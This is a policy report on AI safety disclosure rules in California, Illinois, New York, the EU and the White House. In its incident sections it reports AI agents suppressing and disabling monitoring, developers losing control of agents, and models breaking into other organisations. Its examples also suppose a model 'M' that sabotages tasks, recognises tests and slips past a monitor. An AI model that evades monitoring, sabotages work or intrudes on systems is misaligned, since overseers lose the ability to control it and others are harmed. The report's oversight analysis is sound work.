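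Employees who can read the unredacted text are best placed to notice that a statement is misleading. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company cannot use a contract to prevent these reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

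The definition leaves out many people who might know about a problem. For example, an engineer who filters M's training data may have no formal responsibility for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but it is less certain to protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no rule.

A large developer that breaks SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The maximum is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Anthropic. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so the Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under the law.

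### What happens to the confidential reports

OES must limit access to the summaries about internal use to staff with a specific need to know. California's Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA, does not apply to these summaries, to incident reports from developers or to reports from protected employees. The legislature explained that disclosing the information could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

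This exemption is simpler than the one Boeing relied on. Flyers Rights could make the FAA defend its redactions, and obtained some documents in full. Someone who asked OES for a summary would have little to argue, because the law exempts the reports as a class, whether or not a particular paragraph is sensitive.

The law also gives OES little direction on what to do with the summaries. OES must review incident reports from developers, but the law does not require it to review the summaries. The attorney general and OES may send incident reports and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law has no provision for sharing the summaries.

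In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, sees merit in the law's limited scope but worries that the filings will become a formality, since companies must file even when nothing has changed. It expects the reports to bury useful information about risk unless OES analyses them and shares what it learns. Unlike HSE, OES cannot reject a poor document and keep the company from operating, so a company loses little if its summary is uninformative.

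OES began without a finished system for receiving reports. In early 2026, it had published only interim contact details for companies, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from protected employees. Neither report has to cover the summaries about internal use, so the public may not learn even in general terms what companies say in them. Only a few companies are large enough for the law to cover, so OES may have to leave out useful details about an incident to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

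### Incidents below the threshold

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a weakness in the duty to report incidents. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to people or a catastrophe:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
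4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Hundreds of AI agents can therefore break into another company without the attack meeting any of the first three definitions. CalMatters reports that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower threshold that would cover such attacks.

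The fourth definition is the most relevant to alignment, and it requires no injury. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That might qualify, depending on whether the agents used deception and how much more dangerous the behaviour showed them to be. The developer makes the first judgement, and if it decides that an incident does not qualify, OES may never hear about it. The public cannot ask to see any report the developer does file.

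### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was preparing for more AI cases by late 2025, when he announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

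On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53's penalty clause. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office accused the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 does not. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta wants court orders and the surrender of profits, along with penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. SB 53 allows larger penalties, up to $1 million per violation, but a court order could change how OpenAI tests its models, which may matter more than a fine.

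According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. SB 53's public documents had not disclosed this. Not all of the cases were cyberattacks, and SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of them, but they would interest anyone assessing the company's claim to have its models under control.

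Bonta complains that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoena with little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. Still, the dispute casts doubt on whether the attorney general can easily obtain an unredacted document whenever he suspects an improper redaction. Requiring developers to file the full text in advance would avoid this kind of dispute.

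### Proposals for unredacted findings

Newsom now wants to restore some of what he vetoed. In September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend rules for outside evaluators working inside AI companies and for independent verification of the companies' frameworks. The recommendations came out on 16 November, the day Bonta sued.

California's proposed rules would give the state more information than SB 53 does. Licensed verifiers would test companies against state standards and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. State officials could also order a company to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The company could challenge the order in court.

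Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists several other changes. Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and would have to report more kinds of incidents. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state might also assign verifiers to companies instead of letting them choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so the labs will keep working with them.

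None of this is binding unless the legislature passes it. The verifiers' findings would also go to regulators, and how legislators write the law would determine whether the public sees any of them.

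## Other US state laws: audits, state access and the challenge to compelled disclosure

California's SB 53 does not assign anyone outside an AI company to compare the company's published documents with the full versions. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, gives that job to a private auditor starting in 2028. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the yearly audit as the law's significant step beyond those of the other two states.

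### What an Illinois auditor may see

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes most of its wording from SB 53, including the definition of a large developer, the ten subjects of a frontier AI framework and the permitted reasons for redaction. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

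The company must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted version of anything it has published under the act. To protect its secrets, it can make the auditor read the material on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement and take no notes or copies. A ban on notes could seriously hinder an auditor checking a calculation that draws on thousands of test records.

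Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch auditors the next year.

| Document | Auditor | State | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and transparency reports | Full text | Published version | Published version |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | If reasonably necessary for the audit | Yes, in confidence | No |
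| Audit report | Writes it | Redacted copy | Redacted copy and a high-level summary |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | If reasonably necessary for the audit | Yes, in confidence | No |

The company must publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The company makes the redactions, and the act does not expressly allow the auditor to tell the public whether they were material. METR could do so when it reviewed Anthropic's reports.

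The company must send the redacted report to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and on request must give them access to the report "with redactions". Yet the act also exempts any unredacted audit report in their possession from the state's freedom of information law. Legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain one occasionally, perhaps by subpoena, but did not give it a clear right to request one. Unlike the regulator in British waters, which reads the full safety case, the Illinois regulator reads a version redacted by the company, while a contractor reads the full documents.

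### Compliance or safety

The auditor must say whether the company "substantially complied" with section 10 of the act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and redaction. The report must explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power.

The auditor mostly checks compliance. Suppose M's developer had promised in its framework to test every new model on at least 3,000 sabotage tasks and to monitor it in use. The auditor could confirm both from the company's records and report that the company had complied. The auditor would not have to ask whether M recognised the tests, or whether staff would notice the two acts of sabotage that the monitor was likely to miss.

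But the audit covers more than the developer's own framework, because Section 10 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows redactions only where they are necessary. An auditor who checked these two rules carefully would end up examining part of the safety argument. For example, if the developer told the public that its monitor was highly effective, the auditor would need to know the monitor's catch rate to judge whether that was true.

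The audits may have been intended to cover more than the audit clause says. Another clause lets a company follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the Illinois act, provided that the rule requires independent audits of the company's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Auditing that assessment would be much closer to what METR did for Anthropic. Auditors will probably keep to the narrower wording of the audit clause, since that means less work for them and for the companies that pay them.

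Even a narrow audit could settle some disputes that outsiders cannot. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, half of OpenAI's defence relied on internal evidence about how independently the model could work. An Illinois auditor could ask to see that evidence.

However, the audit happens only once a year and does not have to precede the release or internal use of any model, so M could finish its six months with the safety team before an auditor looked at it. A company can still use a model after a bad report, but the attorney general can sue over the underlying violation, with penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

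### New York's amendments

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than it is now. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to change it. She complained that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

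The final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped the attorney general's access to the full text of developers' safety protocols, which was the most important loss for confidential review. The first version would have had developers publish a redacted protocol and let the attorney general read the unredacted one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version instead sends developers' reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

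National Law Review describes other provisions of the earlier version that have no direct equivalent in the amended one. The earlier version would have required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls and unauthorised use of a model. The amended version requires them to report theft only if it causes death or injury. The earlier version also protected employees who reported serious risks, whereas the amended article has no section on whistleblowers.

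The earlier version also banned knowing "omissions" from required documents, as well as false statements. The ban on omissions might have applied to a company that left out a bad test result. The amended law bans only false or misleading statements, but the attorney general no longer has to prove that the company knew a statement was false. A company can still defend a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

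### What New York publishes and receives

New York and California require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and their redaction rules are the same. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks and reports identical, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects, and California's law does not contain those words. A New York court could therefore find a framework too vague even if it was acceptable in California.

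The new office receives two kinds of confidential document. Developers must send it a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. In California, the developer can set the schedule itself. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as in Illinois, while California allows 15 days. The office may share both kinds of document with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. New York's public records law does not cover them.

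None of this gives the office the unredacted framework or the evidence behind a transparency report, but the office may be able to get more by other means. A large developer cannot operate in New York without filing a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office". The act lists only facts such as the company's owners and addresses for this statement, so using it to demand a safety argument would invite a lawsuit. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department also has broad power to make rules.

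In the amended act, to "assess" large developers means to charge them a share of the office's costs. Government Technology reported that the office would "assess" large developers, which could be mistaken for a safety review.

Both states' secrecy clauses appear to cite the wrong section. New York exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Illinois exempts employees' reports made under section 30 of its act, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. Courts would probably read the clauses as the legislatures intended, though a requester could force the state to argue for that reading.

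### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI companies. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor or publish an audit.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for officially recognised "independent verification organizations". According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature. The report covers the organisation's methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but not what it found at any company. The organisation may redact the report for much the same reasons that a developer may redact documents under SB 53. If someone later sues a developer for harm, a court may consider that an audit took place, which gives companies some reason to commission one.

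AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors give their reports to the companies they audit. The register will show each auditor's qualifications and methods, with trade secrets removed, and the public can use it to report misconduct.

The report must list anything within the scope of the audit that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. If M's developer refused to show an auditor the 3,000 test tasks, and those tasks were within the scope, the auditor would have to say so. Illinois requires a description of the information the auditor reviewed, but does not expressly require a list of what was missing. A company could satisfy both states with one audit, which would combine California's better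 rule on the contents of a report with Illinois's better rule on publishing it. Readers would then learn about the gaps unless the company redacted them.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

All these laws force companies to disclose information, and a lawsuit in California may decide how far a state can go in requiring this. The suit concerns AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models released since 2022, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

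A summary of training data overlaps with a safety argument, though it is not one itself. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide from a policy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction. Outsiders who know nothing about the training data cannot tell whether a company has done this, and even a summary may be too general to show it.

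Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025. It made three constitutional arguments:

1. The law compels the company to speak, in breach of the First Amendment.
2. The law takes its property by destroying trade secrets.
3. The law is too vague to follow.

In its motion to block AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, xAI called it a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how the company trains its models, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. CAIDP points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

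On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction that would have suspended the law during the case. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of the three arguments. The judge has not yet decided whether the law is constitutional, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision in calling it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

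xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and filed its main brief on 15 May. On 22 July a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in support of California. CAIDP expected a decision before the end of 2026.

### The three levels of scrutiny

The outcome of the appeal may depend on how strictly the judges examine the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains which test each side favours.

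| Test | Roughly what the state must show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest, and a law that directly serves it without going much further than necessary | The trial court applied it |
| Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest | California and its supporters |

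California says its interest is giving consumers accurate information before they buy. That reason would be weaker for a safety argument, since few customers would study M's sabotage tests before subscribing. A state could instead cite the more serious interest of preventing catastrophes. But courts are most lenient about laws that require disclosure of plain facts, such as a food's ingredients. A safety argument is full of contested judgements, such as "the risk is very low", which is partly an opinion.

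In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit found that the social media company X was likely to win its First Amendment challenge to reporting provisions in another California law, AB 587, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had opposed the law. AB 587 required platforms to explain how they dealt with contested categories such as hate speech. A judge could see a company's account of its own model's dangers as similar to those explanations, or as closer to an ordinary product warning.

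### Which ruling would threaten safety disclosures

A broad decision applying strict scrutiny would do the most damage to disclosure laws. Transformer reports that it could endanger nearly any such law, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) calls it a potential "roadmap" for challenging all of them. Whitmer and Rashkovich helped bring the coalition's brief, so they have reason to stress the danger, but Rashkovich also told Transformer that the courts would probably side with California. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, though those courts might find it persuasive.

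Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds for lawsuits that delay disclosure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would matter less to the existing safety laws, because all three let developers redact trade secrets. It would be a bigger problem for a future law that required companies to publish the evidence itself, or for Hattingh's proposal to remove the trade-secret exception where the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. A ruling on vagueness would mostly concern the wording of AB 2013.

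SB 315 may also be open to challenge because it makes a company post an auditor's criticism on its own website. This looks more like compelled speech than a duty to post the company's own summary does. Illinois could reduce the risk by publishing the redacted report itself.

### Why a confidential filing might survive

A state that collected safety arguments in confidence could more easily defend itself against a trade-secret challenge. M's data-filtering rules lose their value if competitors read them on a website, but not if a few officials read them and keep them secret. M might have a claim if the state later broke its promise of confidentiality.

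The speech argument is less certain, because the company would still have to write the document, and that would still raise a First Amendment question. But the state could argue that it was gathering information to regulate, as it does with tax returns, and not making the company address the public. Confidential filing would also be easier to defend under strict scrutiny, because it is less restrictive than publication. A company challenging a publication law could use the same reasoning to argue that the state should have required only a confidential filing.

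### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that tried to limit state regulation of AI. States that do not comply risk losing federal broadband funding, Government Technology reports. Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026), and Illinois passed its own law the following year.

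New York may accept a federal system for reporting incidents in place of its own, as long as developers send the state copies of their reports. Illinois may accept a federal substitute for its whole act if the substitute includes equivalent audits. Its conditions do not expressly mention publishing the audit report, so a federal rule that kept audits confidential might qualify.

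## The EU Code of Practice: a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted report on each of their most advanced models, and the public may get a summary. The code comes closer than any American state law to making developers send a regulator their full written argument that a model is safe.

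*Article 55* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires companies to evaluate models that pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. Companies must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect these models against cyberattacks, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

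The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance. Independent experts drafted it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes harm from misaligned models.

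### What the Model Report contains

A signatory must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. It may redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly send its reasons for going ahead with the release.

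The core of the report is the company's "detailed justification" for why the systemic risks are acceptable, which must include its safety margins. The company must also describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and explain how it decided to proceed. It must update the report if something materially undermines the justification, and normally every six months for its most capable models.

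The company also gives the AI Office all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with descriptions of the tasks and the scoring. It includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and the AI Office can ask for more, which it may need to do. Suppose that one in ten of the 3,000 sabotage tests in the earlier example was so artificial that M could recognise it as a test. Five random samples would miss all of these bad tests about 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the power 5), while fifty would miss them about 0.5 per cent of the time.

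Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The other is for a company that searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still finds no qualified evaluator. That company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Model Report includes any available reports by the evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. But the Code does not require an outside review of the company's reasoning, like the one METR did for Anthropic.

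| Part of a safety case | In the Model Report | In the public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Versions of the model, expected uses, conditions that would end the justification | Nothing specific |
| Objectives | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk, with a safety margin | Nothing specific |
| Argument | Detailed justification for why the risk is acceptable | Nothing specific |
| Evidence | Full test results, samples, safeguards and their limitations | High-level descriptions of results and safeguards |

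The Model Report therefore has all four parts of a safety case. It is weaker than an offshore safety case mainly because the regulator does not have to accept it. HSE must accept a safety case before an oil platform can operate, but a company can release an AI model on the day the AI Office receives the report, or even before the full version arrives. The Code also gives no common limit on acceptable risk, so each company must set its own measurable levels and justify them.

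The deadline also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. A signatory promises to continue developing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to send the AI Office a Model Report until the model goes on the market. The safety team could use M for six months before then. The eventual report would have to describe that work, since the Code requires an account of how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models. The duty to report serious incidents starts earlier and covers a model's whole life. A company has five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if the breach caused no deaths.

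### What the public may see

Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. They need not publish a summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks and present no materially different danger. This exception should rarely apply to a company's most capable new model.

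The company decides whether a summary is necessary and what to remove. The AI Office has the full text and could object, but the Code does not make it responsible for approving removals. The Code also sets no publication deadline and, unlike California's SB 53, does not require a company to mark and explain what it removed. M's developer might publish two pages saying that its tests found no sabotage and that it had a monitoring system.

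Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is stricter and requires very large social media platforms to publish their yearly risk assessments. Platforms can redact confidential information, but must justify the redactions in a statement of reasons. The Commission says it assesses both the redactions and the reasons, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*. The Code's drafters could have copied this arrangement.

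Outside evaluators who study a model after its release are another possible source of information for the public. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could criticise a company's argument without having read it, as with Claude Opus 4.6.

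### How the reporting duties changed

For the third draft of the Code, the European Commission offered dedicated workshops to AI companies and to representatives of member states. The drafters planned others for civil society groups and for businesses that build on AI models.

Companies' objections to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) mostly concerned what they would have to do for regulators and evaluators. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argues from the developers' side. It warns that the documentation rules could expose trade secrets and create information hazards. It opposes a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours on risk assessment, assessments every six months of whether companies' frameworks are adequate and being followed, and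 a duty to give evaluators "non-restrictive" access. It does not mention publishing summaries.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) replaced the performance indicators with more precise reporting duties. It contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. Developers got some of what the position paper had asked for. The final text asks for "appropriate" resources instead of a percentage, and a company assesses its framework once a year unless problems arise sooner. But evaluators still have a right to adequate access, computing power and time, and the text gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. Companies must also still update their Model Reports every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

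Meta still refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic has also signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it made the promises about Model Reports but not those about copyright and transparency.

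Meta must still obey the AI Act and show by other means that it does. The Code sets no format for signatories' public summaries, so a company could presumably point to documents it already publishes, such as OpenAI's system cards or Anthropic's redacted risk reports, which contain more than the high-level descriptions the Code requires.

### The duty of secrecy

The Code says the AI Office will handle everything it receives in line with Article 78 of the AI Act. That article requires the Commission and anyone else who helps apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also places EU officials under a general duty of professional secrecy, which continues after they leave their jobs.

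*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends both duties to independent experts who evaluate models on the European Commission's behalf. These experts must also keep adequate security procedures, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't.

The regulation lets outsiders read unredacted documents only on behalf of a company under investigation. Once the Commission has sent the company its preliminary findings, the company's external lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the file under strict terms of disclosure, but they may not share the contents, even with their client. The regulation gives no similar right to a campaign group that wants to check a Model Report, whereas critics could use the NRC's protective orders if they became parties to a case.

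### Asking for a Model Report

An outsider could ask the Commission for a Model Report under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's counterpart to FOIA. The closest precedent began in September 2023, when a journalist requested the social media platform X's first risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused without examining which parts it could release. It argued that it could presume disclosure would harm X's commercial interests and, later, its own investigation of the company.

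The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found this to be maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's record, she recommended in November 2025 that the Commission assess the individual document and grant the widest access possible, and she closed the case in May 2026. By then X itself had published a redacted version, 14 months after the request. The journalist said key parts were missing.

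Someone seeking a Model Report would have a weaker case. In rejecting a presumption that the whole of X's report was secret, the Ombudsman relied heavily on platforms' legal duty to publish their risk assessments. The Code requires publication only of a summary, and only in some cases. EU courts have allowed a general presumption of secrecy for merger and state aid files, where the rules give third parties no access and bind the Commission to confidentiality. A Model Report looks more like those files than X's report did.

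A requester might still get part of a full report. The Commission would have to consider whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. The six aviation experts could not make that argument under FOIA about the 737 MAX. But the Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to release anything, and a lawsuit would probably take years.

### The first information requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, gives 24 August in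 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Some of the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Arab 48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 firms, some of them Chinese. Mondaq says the 30 companies had to answer questions about copyright and training data. Both could be partly right, since Mätzler says companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions under Article 55.

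The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the office had found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

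None of these requests means that a company broke the law, and the Commission has not named all the recipients. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

When the Commission evaluates a model, the law lets it demand the source code, the weights and everything the company's own employees can use. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. OpenAI's embedded assessors have far less access. In urgent cases, the Commission can respond to an apparent breach of the Act by keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

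### Whether secrecy gets the regulator more

The Commission argued for confidentiality in the dispute over X, saying that disclosing the report would damage trust and make platforms and potential informants reluctant to cooperate. The contents of the Model Report give this argument some support. Signatories have agreed to tell the AI Office, at least in outline, how they trained a model, how it differs from their earlier models and how they plan to develop it over the next six months. Anthropic removed similar details from its public report on Claude Opus 4, and METR found that some of them mattered to its assessment.

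Confidentiality has not made every company forthcoming. The position paper objected to documentation rules on trade-secret grounds, even though much of the material would go to officials. Although OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures inadequate and resorted to formal requests. Like Boeing, an AI company that wants to sell its product has to supply what the law demands. It could withhold a model from the EU, but it would lose the customers there. Moving its headquarters would not exempt it, since the Act covers anyone who places a model on the EU market (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

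### Who can check the AI Office

Confidential review depends on the reviewers' ability. In February 2025, 18 months before enforcement began, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) described the Commission as under-resourced. The Commission can now draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. In September 2026, a month after its enforcement powers began, the Commission was also building secure facilities so that it could test models without relying on companies' word, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This suggests that it was not yet fully equipped to check a Model Report's evidence.

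Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts that person has had with an AI company in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but many of the people with the most experience of testing frontier models got it by working with the developers. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both have agreements with OpenAI. The rule does not automatically exclude such people, so the Commission will sometimes have to choose between independence and experience.

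Even a capable AI Office could misjudge a company's report, and the Code does not require the Office to publish its assessment. Employees who know that a company has misled the Office can use its new whistleblower tool, but they would not necessarily know how officials had interpreted the evidence. Outsiders at least know what the Code requires a report to include, whereas the White House keeps its criteria for reviewing models secret.

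Researchers can make their own assessments from public evidence. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, rated 18 models on the Code's four main risks using 19 public benchmarks. Users can trace each rating to the tests behind it and view either a model's average result or its worst. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers used the worst result instead of the average.

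A public summary could easily omit a gap like that. Suppose M's monitor caught 95 per cent of sabotage attempts on nine kinds of task, but only 45 per cent on a tenth. If the company tested each kind equally often, it could truthfully publish an average of 90 per cent. The AI Office would have the separate results and could ask about the tenth, but someone who read only the summary would not know that one result was much lower.

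## The White House's confidential review of AI models before release

The White House has set up a voluntary review of new AI models. Unlike the EU, it has kept the rules confidential, so only the government and the companies it invites know what the review involves.

### How the review began

On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give it new models before release so that government scientists could test them for security flaws. Within a week, the department had removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), and it was not clear why. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the department, was responsible for the testing.

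Officials worried about models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. According to Mondaq, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber changed the administration's mind about getting involved. President Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

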